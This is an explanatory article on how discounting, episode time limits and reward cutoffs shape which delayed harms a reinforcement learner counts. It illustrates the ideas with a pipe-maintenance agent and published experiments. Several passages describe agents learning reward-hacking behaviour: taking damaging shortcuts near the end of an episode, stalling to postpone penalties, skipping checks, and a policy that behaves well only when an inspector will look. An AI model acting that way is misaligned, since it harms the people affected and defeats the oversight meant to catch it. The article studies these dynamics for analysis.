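# How episode limits and discounting determine which consequences a reinforcement learner values

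## How does a reinforcement learner come to value a consequence?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical score. Engineers have used it to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and large language models. The program receives its score in pieces as it works, so whoever sets up the training has to decide when to stop counting and how much weight to give later pieces. Those two decisions largely determine which consequences of an action can affect what the program learns, and they matter most for actions that raise the score immediately but do harm slowly.

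The agent is the program that learns, and the environment is everything it interacts with. At each step $t$, the agent receives a description of the current situation, the state $S_t$, and picks an action $A_t$. The environment then returns a number, the reward $R_{t+1}$, and a new state $S_{t+1}$. A penalty is a negative reward. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters.

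A reinforcement learner gets a numerical reward after it acts, and the reward may come long after the decision that earned it, as Bista (2026) stresses in *Reinforcement Learning*. The learner never sees the right action, whereas in supervised learning every training example includes the right answer.

### The shortcut and the leak

Suppose an agent maintains the pipes in a building. At some step, it can repair a pipe properly or take a shortcut. The shortcut costs 1 unit less now, but it always causes a leak $D$ steps later, and the leak always costs 10 units.

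Suppose the proper repair scores 0. The shortcut brings +1 at once and −10 after $D$ steps. If both rewards count in full, the shortcut totals −9 whether $D$ is three or three thousand, so it is always worse than the proper repair.

But training doesn't have to count the leak in full. If it gives the leak a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, the shortcut scores $1 - 10w$, which is positive when $w$ is below one tenth. Training can end up favouring the shortcut either because the set-up makes $w$ that small, or because it leaves $w$ at 1 but fails to attribute the leak to the action that caused it.

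### Reward, return and value

A single reward covers a single step. What the learner is supposed to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards after a given step:

$$G_t = \sum_{i \ge 1} \gamma^{\,i-1} R_{t+i}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. The next reward has weight 1, the one after it $\gamma$, the one after that $\gamma^2$, and so on. The calculations below use $\gamma = 1$, so late rewards weigh as much as early ones.

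The return depends on chance and on what the agent does later, so the useful quantity is its average, called the expected return. The value function $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return when the agent starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$. The action-value function $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return when the agent first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$.

An action can have a high immediate reward but a low value. Bista gives the example of a drone that works as a flying base station and is running low on battery. Hovering over a crowd of users brings a high immediate reward. Flying off to recharge brings a lower one but may have a higher value, because a drone with a dead battery can't serve any users. The shortcut likewise has an immediate reward of +1 but a value of −9.

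The agent has to learn these values, and it observes only states and rewards. In the sense that matters during training, a learner values a consequence only if the consequence changes a reward and that reward changes the estimated value (or the probability) of the action that led to it.

### Two routes from a reward back to an action

The simpler route is to wait. The agent acts until the run is over, the algorithm adds up the rewards that followed each action, and it moves its estimate for that action towards the total:

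$$Q(S_t, A_t) \leftarrow Q(S_t, A_t) + \eta\,[\,G_t - Q(S_t, A_t)\,]$$

This method is called Monte Carlo learning, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets how far each update moves the estimate. If the estimate for the shortcut starts at 0 and $\eta = 1$, one leaky run moves it to −9. The length of the delay doesn't matter, provided the run lasts long enough to include the leak. However, *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that Monte Carlo methods change their estimates only when an episode ends, which restricts them to tasks whose episodes end.

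The REINFORCE algorithm uses no table of values. It adjusts the policy directly, making actions more probable in proportion to the return that followed them. When it is applied to a language model, the actions are the tokens (word fragments) of a response, and every token receives the same signal whether it helped or not. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the method's high variance to this uniform signal.

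Variance makes slow damage hard to detect. Suppose the other costs in a run, such as those from frost and old boilers, have a standard deviation of 30 units. Averaging over $n$ runs with the shortcut and $n$ without leaves an uncertainty of about $30\sqrt{2/n}$ on the difference. If the true difference is 9, reducing the uncertainty to half of that takes roughly 90 runs of each kind. Although the leak is included in the sum every time at full weight, a learner with only twenty runs could easily miss it.

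The second route does not wait. It relies on the fact that a return is the next reward plus the return from the next state, $G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1}$. Since the algorithm already has an estimate of what the next state is worth, it can put that estimate in place of the rewards that have not yet arrived:

$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \eta\,[\,R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)\,]$$

This is temporal-difference (TD) learning, and updating one estimate from another is called bootstrapping. *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (Murphy, 2024) presents TD as the more efficient method, because each update involves the randomness of one step instead of a whole run, and because it also works on tasks that never end. The drawback is bias, since any error in the estimate for the next state carries over into the update.

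The leak example shows how a penalty propagates in this way. Let $D = 3$, and call the three states between the shortcut and the leak $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$. The agent receives +1 on entering $s_1$, 0 on each of the next two transitions, and −10 on leaving $s_3$, which ends the run. All estimates start at 0, $\eta = 1$, and the agent takes the shortcut in every run.

| After run | Estimate for the shortcut | $V(s_1)$ | $V(s_2)$ | $V(s_3)$ |
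|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| 2 | +1 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| 3 | +1 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| 4 | −9 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

For three runs the learner estimates that the shortcut gains 1, because information about the bad consequence moves back one state per run and reaches the decision only in the fourth. With a delay of $D$ steps, this simple version needs $D + 1$ runs, and more if $\eta$ is smaller. Practical algorithms often add up several real rewards before using an estimate, which moves the information back faster. For language models, Yang and colleagues find that most training methods default to Monte Carlo.

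Unlike Monte Carlo, TD also needs the states between an action and its consequence to carry information about that consequence. Suppose the agent's sensors cannot tell a botched pipe from a sound one until it leaks, and the agent keeps no memory of what it did. Then $s_1$ looks the same after either repair, and both repairs share one estimate, $V(s_1)$. If the agent takes the shortcut half the time, that estimate settles around −5. The shortcut then scores 1 − 5 = −4 and the proper repair 0 − 5 = −5, so the agent prefers the shortcut. The shortcut would score higher at any other ratio too, because both scores include the same $V(s_1)$ and only the shortcut adds +1. A Monte Carlo learner in the same building would average the complete returns and get −9 for the shortcut and 0 for the proper repair.

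*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) analyses a similar failure, in which the agent cannot see how much time remains, so states that differ only in the time remaining look identical. In the paper's grid-world example too, complete returns avoid the false values that bootstrapping spreads, although they are not enough for every task where the agent needs to know the time. The obvious remedy in the pipes example is to give the agent memory, because an agent that remembers taking the shortcut is in a different state from one that does not.

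Neither route helps with an action that the agent never tries. If the agent settles on the shortcut during those first three runs and never tries the proper repair, it has no experience to teach it what the proper repair is worth. Training algorithms therefore keep some randomness in the choice of actions.

### Episodes and how they end

Training is normally divided into episodes, each a single run of interaction from a starting state to a stop. The environment then resets to a fresh starting state, and Murphy notes that the agent will typically reinitialise its internal state as well. For the maintenance agent, a reset means a new building, so if a botched pipe has not leaked by the end of the episode, the leak never happens.

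An episode can end by termination or truncation, and a learner should treat the two differently. Termination means the task itself has ended, for example because the robot has fallen over, the game is lost or the answer is finished. No reward can follow, so the value of a terminal state is always 0, as *True Online Temporal-Difference Learning* (2015) states. Truncation means something outside the task stopped the episode when it could have continued. Pardo and colleagues train a simulated one-legged robot to hop forward. The episode terminates if the robot falls. It can also stop when the step counter reaches 300, even in mid-hop, but a robot meant to hop indefinitely would have received more rewards. Pardo and colleagues call it a common mistake to treat truncation as termination.

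Whether a stop is a real ending or only a cutoff depends on the task and can't be determined from the step count alone. If a demolition crew knocks the building down at step 300, a botched pipe in it is worth 0 from then on. If only the simulator stops at step 300, the pipe is worth −10, but the records don't show it. Language models have both kinds of ending. In the usual formulation, which Yang and colleagues set out, an episode is one complete response, and it ends when the model emits a special end marker or the response reaches a maximum length.

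### The last action and the reward cutoff

Consequences can still count after the agent stops acting. For example, when a language model has finished writing a program, an automatic test suite may run it and return pass or fail. That result is the reward, even though the model took its last action before the tests began. Formally, the result becomes the reward of the final step, however much later it arrives, and so it counts toward the return of every earlier action.

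The relevant limit is therefore the reward cutoff, the latest moment at which a consequence can still change the reward used in training. Suppose the maintenance agent takes its shortcut at step 40 and finishes work at step 50, and an inspector grades the building at what would have been step 80. With $D = 5$, the pipe leaks at step 45, while the agent is still there. With $D = 30$, it leaks at step 70, after the agent has stopped, but the inspector finds a wet floor and can deduct the 10 units. With $D = 60$, it leaks at step 100, too late to affect the reward.

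Only that last leak is post-episode damage in the sense that matters here: harm from an action within the episode that appears only after the reward cutoff. If the inspection moved to step 101, the leak would lower the reward like any other counted damage, even if the agent acted exactly as before. A late cutoff allows damage to count but doesn't guarantee that it will, because an inspector who visits at step 80 and looks only at the paintwork would miss the step-70 leak.

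### Three questions to keep apart

People who say that an agent "ignores" later damage may mean any of three things.

They may mean that the objective leaves it out. One can check this on paper before training starts, by working out from the definition of the return whether the −10 appears in the sum, and with what weight.

Or they may mean that the learning algorithm cannot detect the consequence. The agent with the poor sensors had an objective that counted the leak in full, but its TD updates still favoured the shortcut. Too few runs or too little variety in the actions can have the same effect. To judge whether the algorithm can detect a consequence, one has to know the algorithm, the observations and the data.

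Finally, saying that a trained agent "cares about" a consequence can mean that its choices depend on that consequence. The return is a quantity used in training, but training produces a policy, a function from states to action probabilities, which may run without any reward after deployment. Two policies might repair every pipe properly in every training episode, one because its choices depend on whether the building will flood and the other because its choices depend on whether an inspector will come. Their returns are identical, so the rewards from those episodes can't distinguish them. They would behave differently on the first job where the agent can tell that nobody will inspect.

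## How far ahead does a discount factor let a cost count?

When γ is below 1, the weight $w$ of the 10-unit leak is $\gamma^D$, which shrinks with every step of delay. At γ = 0.99, a leak 100 steps away counts as 3.7 units and a leak 500 steps away as 0.07 units. The shortcut gains 1 unit, so it becomes worth taking somewhere between those two delays.

### The break-even delay

Suppose an action brings a benefit $b$ immediately and a cost $C$ after $D$ steps, while the alternative scores 0. The action's return is $b - \gamma^D C$, so the objective discourages it only if $\gamma^D C > b$. Taking logarithms gives the delay at which the benefit and the cost balance:

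$$D^* = \frac{\ln(C/b)}{-\ln \gamma}$$

The action has a negative return if the cost arrives before $D^*$, and a higher return than doing no harm if the cost arrives later. The table gives $D^*$ in steps for a benefit of 1.

| γ | Cost of 10 (the leak) | Cost of 1,000 | Cost of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 22 | 66 | 131 |
| 0.99 | 229 | 687 | 1,375 |
| 0.999 | 2,301 | 6,904 | 13,809 |

The distance at which a cost still counts grows only logarithmically with its size. A million-unit cost is 100,000 times larger than the leak's, but it counts only six times as far ahead. To make training count a leak 3,000 steps away, a designer could keep γ at 0.99 and raise the penalty from 10 units to more than 12 trillion, or keep the penalty at 10 and raise γ to just above 0.9992.

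Discounting also limits how far ahead a permanent harm counts. A harm that starts after $D$ steps and then costs 1 unit at every step forever has a discounted cost of $\gamma^D/(1-\gamma)$. At γ = 0.99, this equals a single cost of 100 units at step $D$, so the harm outweighs the shortcut's gain only if it starts within about 458 steps.

### Steps, half-lives and seconds

Practitioners usually summarise a discount factor by its effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is the sum of the reward weights $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ it is 100 steps. An undiscounted run with a 1% chance of stopping after every step would also last 100 steps on average, and its rewards would have the same expected weights as under discounting.

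The effective horizon is a rough scale, not a cutoff. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away still has 37% of its full weight. For γ close to 1, the break-even delay is about $\ln(C/b)$ effective horizons, or 2.3 for the leak and 13.8 for the million-unit cost. Some engineers prefer the half-life, the delay at which a reward's weight falls to one half. It equals $\ln 2/(-\ln\gamma)$, or about 69 steps at γ = 0.99.

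These horizons are measured in steps, so converting them to clock time requires knowing how long a step lasts. If the maintenance agent acts once a day, γ = 0.99 lets the leak count up to 229 days ahead. If it acts every 0.133 seconds, the same γ lets the leak count up to 30 seconds ahead. Making an agent act twice as often without changing γ halves its horizon in clock time. Replacing γ with its square root restores the old horizon.

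The 0.133-second step comes from OpenAI Five, a system that learned the team video game Dota 2 by playing against itself. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or roughly 20,000 moves. OpenAI (2018) reported raising γ during training from 0.998 to 0.9997, which lengthened the half-life from 46 seconds to five minutes. OpenAI trained the system with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that adjusts a policy in small steps. The paper that introduced PPO used half-lives of at most half a second.

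*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an experiment in which a skilled agent, trained with an effective horizon of 180 seconds, continued training with several different horizons. Longer horizons raised its win rate, with diminishing returns, up to the longest ones tried, 6 to 12 minutes. So rewards several minutes away could influence what the agent learned. The final version of OpenAI Five used 840 seconds, but a second agent, trained from scratch with a horizon that never exceeded 360 seconds, won over 98% of its games against the final version, so that last extension wasn't essential to playing well.

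### A longer horizon can make the choice worse

Raising γ can move an agent away from the choice it would make if every reward and cost counted in full. Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026) give an example in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*. An agent at a fork can go left and receive 10 at once, or go right and receive 0, then +50, then −50. Without discounting, the right branch totals 0, so the left branch is better.

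With discounting, the right branch is worth $50\gamma - 50\gamma^2$. This exceeds 10 when $\gamma^2 - \gamma + 0.2 < 0$, so the agent prefers the right branch for γ between about 0.28 and 0.72. Below that range, it discounts the gain of 50 so heavily that it prefers the immediate 10. Within the range, it gives the gain enough weight to pursue it but discounts the later loss too much to be deterred. Above the range, the loss counts almost as much as the gain, and the agent prefers the immediate 10 again. Raising γ from 0.2 to 0.5 therefore moves the agent from the safe branch to the hazardous one.

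Since $50\gamma(1-\gamma)$ is positive for every γ strictly between 0 and 1, an agent whose left branch gave no reward would go right however close γ came to 1. For any γ in this range, a later loss never fully cancels an earlier gain of the same size.

The best γ depends on the task. Samiei and colleagues also trained simple agents in grid worlds, where those that had to collect 40 scattered rewards did best with effective horizons of 16 or 32 steps. In a task with a distant jackpot that disappeared after a time limit, the best horizon was 128 steps.

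### Why designers discount anyway

Setting γ to 1 would remove this distortion, but in a task that never ends, the undiscounted return can be infinite. An agent that earns 1 unit per step and an agent that earns 2 would both have infinite returns, so we couldn't rank them by return. If no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$ in magnitude, discounting with γ below 1 keeps the magnitude of every return at or below $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$.

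Discounting also makes value estimates converge. Suppose an algorithm replaces every estimate with the expected next reward plus γ times the estimate for the next state. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, a property called contraction. Convergence slows as γ approaches 1. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) note in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* that the work needed to find an optimal policy grows with $1/(1-\gamma)$, and with its cube for some methods that have to learn the environment from experience. If every episode has a maximum length and rewards are bounded, returns are finite even without discounting.

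Discounting also reduces the variance of returns in episodic tasks. If each step adds independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, an undiscounted return over 1,000 steps has a variance of $1{,}000\sigma^2$. At γ = 0.99, the variance is about $50\sigma^2$. But discounting weakens the signal from late damage far more than the noise. For a leak 500 steps away, it divides the standard deviation of the noise by about 4.5 and the leak's contribution by 152. The lower variance helps an algorithm learn about nearby consequences, but the distant leak counts for less in the objective and is harder to detect.

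Another reason is scarce data. A learner with few observations estimates distant consequences badly, and a high γ lets those errors accumulate. In 2015, Jiang, Kulesza, Singh and Lewis asked how far ahead an agent should plan when its model of the environment is inaccurate, and found that planning less far ahead could give better results. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, then showed that for several TD methods, lowering γ is equivalent to adding a regularisation term, a penalty that keeps a learner from fitting its data too closely. Some algebra makes this plausible. Let γ be the intended discount factor and $\gamma'$ a lower one. The correction in a TD update becomes

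$$R + \gamma' V(s') - V(s) = [\,R + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,] - (\gamma - \gamma')\,V(s')$$

The last term pulls estimates towards zero, most strongly where the estimate for the next state is large. In experiments, Amit and colleagues found that the benefit depended strongly on the data, including its amount and distribution. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (2024) reports that shorter horizons can be especially helpful when the agent sees only part of the state, as with the sensors that cannot distinguish a botched pipe from a sound one.

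In these cases, the designer may not believe that late costs matter less. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that when neural networks do the learning, a lower γ generally gives more stable performance, even if the real objective has no discounting. The training objective still discounts the cost of the leak when the designer chooses γ to help the algorithm.

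Long horizons can also weaken short-range skill. In *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) trained policies on recorded behaviour, using situations from later in each recording as goals. A distant goal gives little information about which action to take now, because later actions can undo or overwrite earlier ones. Policies trained on more distant goals became worse at reaching nearby ones. The decline was severe for policies that imitated the recorded actions and milder for those trained with reinforcement learning.

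### When the horizon is shorter than the task

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) studied the opposite problem. Their agents adjusted the population size of an evolutionary search algorithm as it solved OneMax, a puzzle that requires finding a hidden string of bits. They started with γ = 0.99, which gives an effective horizon of 100 steps. A good policy derived from theory needed about 67 steps for 50 bits and about 150 steps for 100 bits. DDQN, an algorithm that learns action values by bootstrapping, matched the theoretical policy at 50 bits and fell 8% behind at 100.

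Longer puzzles are harder for many reasons, so this pattern alone proves little. The team therefore varied γ and found that the short horizon was limiting the learner's performance in this case. With the original reward and 100 bits, raising γ from 0.99 to 1 reduced the number of evaluations DDQN needed per bit from 6.4 to 5.5, better than the theoretical policy's 5.9. With 300 bits, the number fell from 8.6 to 6.0, compared with 6.3 for the theoretical policy.

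A higher γ didn't always help, though. When Nguyen and colleagues subtracted a constant from every reward to encourage exploration, DDQN did better at γ = 0.99 than at γ = 1. PPO failed to match the theoretical policy at 100 bits or more with any γ they tried, even γ = 1, which counts late rewards in full. The researchers point to the variance of the return, which, among runs of equal length, stayed around 20 at γ = 0.99 but rose steeply at γ = 1.

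### Optimality without a chosen discount factor

At the fork, the ranking of the two branches changes at γ ≈ 0.28 and again at γ ≈ 0.72, but not at any higher γ. In any environment with finitely many states and actions, the ranking of two policies can likewise change only finitely often as γ increases, because the discounted value of a fixed policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) explains that the range of discount factors splits into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal policy.

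A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal throughout the last segment, for every γ sufficiently close to 1. At the fork, such a policy goes left. In the pipes example, it repairs the pipe properly no matter how long the leak would take to appear, as long as the delay is finite. *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (2025) credits Blackwell with proving that such policies exist when states and actions are finite.

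The discount factor γ may have to be extremely close to 1. For the shortcut, the last segment starts at $\gamma = 10^{-1/D}$, an effective horizon of roughly $D/2.3$, which is manageable if someone knows $D$. But Allamigeon and colleagues cite constructed environments with random transitions in which the required effective horizon grows like $2^{n/3}$, where $n$ is the number of states. With only 90 states, that is about a billion steps. Allamigeon and colleagues study two-player games, which include ordinary reinforcement learning as the one-player case. In October 2026 they still described it as an open question whether an algorithm could find Blackwell-optimal policies for such games in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

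Average-reward learning does not use discounting. The agent maximises its average reward per step over an endless run. *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (2026) describes this approach as particularly useful when an optimal policy keeps returning to the same states. Recurring damage counts in full, however long it takes to appear. If the maintenance agent takes a shortcut every 100 steps and each shortcut causes a leak, the long-run average is −0.09 units per step whether each leak appears ten steps later or ten thousand.

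A single leak, however, has no effect on the long-run average, even at a cost of a million units, because that cost is divided by a number of steps that grows without limit. Bias optimality, a stricter criterion, does count such one-off costs, by also comparing the temporary gains and losses of policies that have the same long-run average. *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* ranks it as more demanding than average-reward optimality and less demanding than Blackwell optimality.

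To learn from average reward, an agent needs a task that continues indefinitely and an estimate $\rho$ of its average reward. The TD correction becomes $R - \rho + V(s') - V(s)$. Without γ, errors are no longer guaranteed to shrink. *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (2026) points out that the corresponding operation is not a contraction, however distance is measured. Adding the same constant to every value also leaves every correction unchanged, so the solution is not unique, and researchers have to add an assumption or a constraint to select one.

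### Discounting pays for delay

Discounting also makes rewards worth less the later they arrive, so an agent gains by reaching them sooner, even if the steps it skips would have done useful work. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call this a "length tax" in *ProCredit* and state it as a proposition about language-model agents that work in turns.

Take a run, and let $F_t$ be the discounted value, at turn $t$, of all the rewards that arrive after some later turn $p$. Now insert one extra turn after $p$ that changes nothing in the environment. Every reward after $p$ arrives one turn later and picks up another factor of γ, so $F_t$ becomes $\gamma F_t$. The return from turn $t$ therefore falls by

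$$(1-\gamma)\,F_t$$

At γ = 0.95, one extra turn before a reward reduces its contribution to the earlier turns' returns by 5%, and ten extra turns reduce it by about 40%. At γ = 1, extra turns don't reduce it.

Ma and colleagues tested this on AppWorld, a set of tasks that agents complete by operating simulated apps. Their method runs a task's acceptance checks after every turn and rewards the agent for each increase in the share of checks passed. They trained Qwen3.5 models of three sizes, with three runs for each setting. Using γ = 1 instead of γ = 0.95 raised the completion rate by about 3 percentage points for the 4-billion-parameter model, 10 for the 9-billion model and 13 for the 35-billion model. The smallest gain is hard to distinguish from variation between runs, but the other two are substantial.

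The discounted agents' runs were 9% shorter at 4 billion parameters and 20% shorter at 9 billion than those of agents trained with GRPO, a standard method that compares several attempts at the same task. On hard tasks, lowering γ from 1 to 0.95 reduced the 9-billion-parameter model's average run from 31 turns to 24, but it also reduced the success rate from 19.4% to 9.8%. On easy tasks, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 88.6%.

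Ma and colleagues' training records support the explanation. They looked at groups of attempts that had all succeeded at the same task. At γ = 0.95, the shortest attempt received the highest average credit in 92–94% of groups. When they recalculated the credit for the same attempts with γ = 1, the share fell to 5–16%. They discounted only the part of the training signal that compares individual turns, so the experiment doesn't show what a fully discounted objective would do.

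A preference for speed can be useful when the extra steps are superfluous. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, used discounting to shorten the written reasoning of language models, which received a reward of 1 for a correct answer. If $p$ is the probability of success and $L$ the average length of a successful response, then for γ very close to 1 the objective is approximately

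$$p\,[\,1 - (1-\gamma)(L - 1)\,]$$

With γ close enough to 1, differences in $p$ outweigh differences in length, so length only breaks ties. On a set of school mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model shortened its responses by 22%, from 218 to 170 tokens, and kept its accuracy at 91.1%. Ayoub and colleagues had chosen a γ that preserved accuracy in training, which partly explains why accuracy held up. In a separate test, lower values of γ shortened responses further but could reduce accuracy. ProCredit's γ of 0.95 per turn may well have been too low for long tasks, since a success 30 turns away kept only 21% of its weight.

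A discounted agent may learn to skip careful checks. Suppose the only later reward is for success, and a check takes one turn and raises the probability of success from $q$ to $q'$. The check increases the expected return only if $\gamma q' > q$. At $\gamma = 0.95$, a check that raises the probability from 90% to 93% lowers the expected return, although it prevents three failures in every hundred attempts.

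### Postponing a penalty

The proof of the length tax holds whether the later rewards are positive or negative. If they are penalties, $F_t$ is negative and the extra turn raises the return. At γ = 0.95, a wasted turn discounts every later penalty by a further 5%.

Suppose the maintenance agent finds a faulty pipe that will leak in 20 steps. At γ = 0.99, the leak counts as a penalty of 8.2 units. Taping the pipe would postpone the leak by 100 steps without preventing it, reducing the penalty to 3.0 units. The agent would therefore gain by taping the pipe if doing so carried a penalty of less than 5.2 units, even though the leak would eventually do the same damage.

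The agent can gain by postponing damage even if the damage grows in the meantime. Waiting $k$ steps multiplies the damage's weight by $\gamma^k$, so the agent gains as long as the damage grows by a factor of less than $\gamma^{-k}$. At γ = 0.99, that factor is about 2.7 over 100 steps, so the agent would choose a 27-unit leak at step 120 over a 10-unit leak at step 20. Allamigeon and colleagues translate a discount factor into an interest rate, $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, which here is about 1% per step. The agent prefers to postpone any damage that grows more slowly than this rate.

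The agent can also postpone the repair forever. Suppose fixing the pipe now carries a penalty of 10, while keeping it taped carries a penalty of 0.09 at every step. At γ = 0.99, the discounted penalty for taping forever is 9, so the agent prefers taping to the repair. Without discounting, the total penalty for taping exceeds the repair's after 112 steps. An average-reward learner would choose the repair, because its long-run average reward is 0 per step, compared with −0.09 for taping.

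Ma and colleagues measured how discounting affects agents working towards rewards, but did not test whether agents learn to stall when penalties lie ahead. The objective creates the incentive to stall, but an agent can learn to do so only if it finds a way to postpone the penalty during exploration and the algorithm detects the difference in return. Discounting alone gradually reduces the weight of a postponed leak, but a leak delayed past the reward cutoff has no weight at all.

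## What happens to costs that fall after a time limit?

Discounting shrinks a late cost, whereas a time limit can remove it altogether. If every episode stops after step $T$, the return from step $t$ contains only the rewards that arrive by then:

$$G_{t:T} = \sum_{i=1}^{T-t} \gamma^{\,i-1} R_{t+i}$$

This is the finite-horizon return. A cost at step $T+1$ is not in the sum, so it has zero weight, however large it is. Even the 12-trillion-unit penalty that could offset discounting over 3,000 steps has no effect if the episode stops before the leak.

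Discounting depends on the delay between an action and its cost, but a time limit depends on when the cost arrives. Suppose γ = 1, $T$ = 1,000 and a pipe leaks 300 steps after a botched repair. If the agent botches the repair at step 10, the leak counts in full. If it botches the repair at step 900, the leak doesn't count at all. The same action, with the same consequences, is a mistake early in the episode and profitable near the end. (This assumes that nobody inspects the building afterwards, so that the time limit is also the reward cutoff.)

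### The leak with a clock and without one

Suppose the maintenance agent can take a shortcut at each of the 1,000 steps. As before, each shortcut gains 1 unit and causes a 10-unit leak $D$ steps later. With $D$ = 300, a shortcut scores −9 at steps 1 to 700 and +1 at steps 701 to 1,000. A time-aware agent, which can observe how many steps remain, can learn to repair pipes properly for the first 700 steps and take the shortcut at each of the remaining 300. For any $D$ up to 1,000, it takes the shortcut in the last $D$ steps.

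A time-unaware agent can't make that switch, because a pipe at step 50 looks the same to it as a pipe at step 950. If its chances to take the shortcut are spread evenly over the episode, a fraction $D/T$ of them come too late for the leak to count. Averaged over all of them, a shortcut costs

$$10\left(1 - \frac{D}{T}\right)$$

| Delay $D$ | Time-aware agent takes the shortcut | Average cost without a clock | Average score of a shortcut | Time-unaware agent takes the shortcut |
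|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | in the last 100 steps | 9 | −8 | never |
| 300 | in the last 300 steps | 7 | −6 | never |
| 600 | in the last 600 steps | 4 | −3 | never |
| 900 | in the last 900 steps | 1 | 0 | indifferent |
| 950 | in the last 950 steps | 0.5 | +0.5 | always |

Taking the shortcut only some of the time wouldn't help the time-unaware agent, since it would earn the same average score on fewer shortcuts.

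At $D$ = 300, the time-unaware agent repairs every pipe properly, including the 300 whose leaks would never have lowered its return. The time-aware agent earns 300 units more per episode, which makes it the better agent by the training objective, but it leaves behind 300 leaks that do 3,000 units of damage. At $D$ = 950, the time-unaware agent does slightly more damage than the time-aware one, because it takes all 1,000 shortcuts, including 50 whose leaks count in full. Hiding the time from the agent therefore protects against moderately slow damage but not against very slow damage.

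The result also depends on when the agent gets chances to take the shortcut. Without a clock, taking it gives a higher average return whenever fewer than one chance in ten comes early enough for the leak to happen before the time limit. If every job leaves the pipework to the last 250 steps, a leak with a 300-step delay always comes after the limit, so the agent takes every shortcut with or without a clock.

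A time limit can also shorten the break-even delay under a discounted objective. At γ = 0.99, a limit of 1,000 steps lowers the delay from 229 steps to about 206 for a time-unaware agent, because the agent's average includes zeros for costs that would fall after the limit.

### Why the agent without a clock learns an average

The underlying problem is state aliasing: situations that differ in a way that matters look identical to the agent. Pardo and colleagues describe a time-limited environment as a stack of $T$ copies of the same environment, one for each step, with a terminal state at the bottom. Every action moves the agent down to the next copy. A time-aware agent learns a separate value $v(s, T-t)$ for each state in each copy. In TD learning, it moves that value towards the target

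$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the episode ends} \\ r + \gamma\, v(s', T-t-1) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $r$ is the reward it has just received and $s'$ is the next state.

A time-unaware agent assigns each state one value, regardless of how much time remains. Updates at the time limit move that value towards $r$ alone, while other updates move it towards $r$ plus the estimate for the next state. The value settles on a mixture of the two.

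To such an agent, the time limit looks like a random chance that the episode will stop. Pardo and colleagues point out that this chance depends on the agent's behaviour. An agent that spends the whole episode in its starting state sees a $1/T$ chance per step that the episode will end there. If it always leaves that state at once, the chance appears to be zero. So the apparent rules of the environment change as the policy changes, which can make training unstable.

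An agent may still be able to tell the time when the clock is left out of its observations. If the limit never varies, an agent with memory can count its steps to work out how many remain. Other observations, such as the distance a robot has travelled, can also reveal the time. The maintenance agent might estimate it from the number of pipes it has repaired.

### Saving a risk for the last step

Pardo and colleagues' simplest example, the Last Moment problem, has two states. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It cannot leave state B, where every further step brings a reward of −1. The episode ends after $T$ steps.

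A time-aware agent can learn to stay for $T-1$ steps and jump on the last one, which earns 1 unit and no penalties. A time-unaware agent can't tell which step is last. If it jumps at the first of 1,000 steps, its total is 1 − 999 = −998, so its best option is to stay.

Without a time limit, the penalties in state B continue forever, and the return from jumping is

$$1 - \gamma - \gamma^2 - \dots = 1 - \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} = \frac{1-2\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

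This is positive only if γ is below 1/2, which means an effective horizon of less than two steps. At γ = 0.99, the return from jumping is −98. With the time limit, a time-aware agent jumps on the last step even at γ = 1, because the penalties would come after the episode ends and so aren't counted in the return.

In the Last Moment problem, an agent that can't observe the remaining time only loses a reward. In other tasks, it can also waste moves on rewards it can't reach. In Pardo and colleagues' two-goal grid world, an agent starts in a random cell and has three steps to reach either a goal worth 50 or one worth 20. Each move gives a reward of −1, and staying in place gives 0. The time-aware agent learned to go to the nearest goal if it had enough time and otherwise to stay where it was. The time-unaware agent always headed for the nearest goal, even when it couldn't get there in time.

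The false hope comes from bootstrapping. A cell next to the larger goal has a value of 49, which is correct if at least one step remains. A third of the moves from any cell farther away happen on the last step, so the agent bootstraps from the next cell only two thirds of the time:

$$v(s) = \tfrac{2}{3}\left(-1 + \gamma \max_{s'} v(s')\right) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-1)$$

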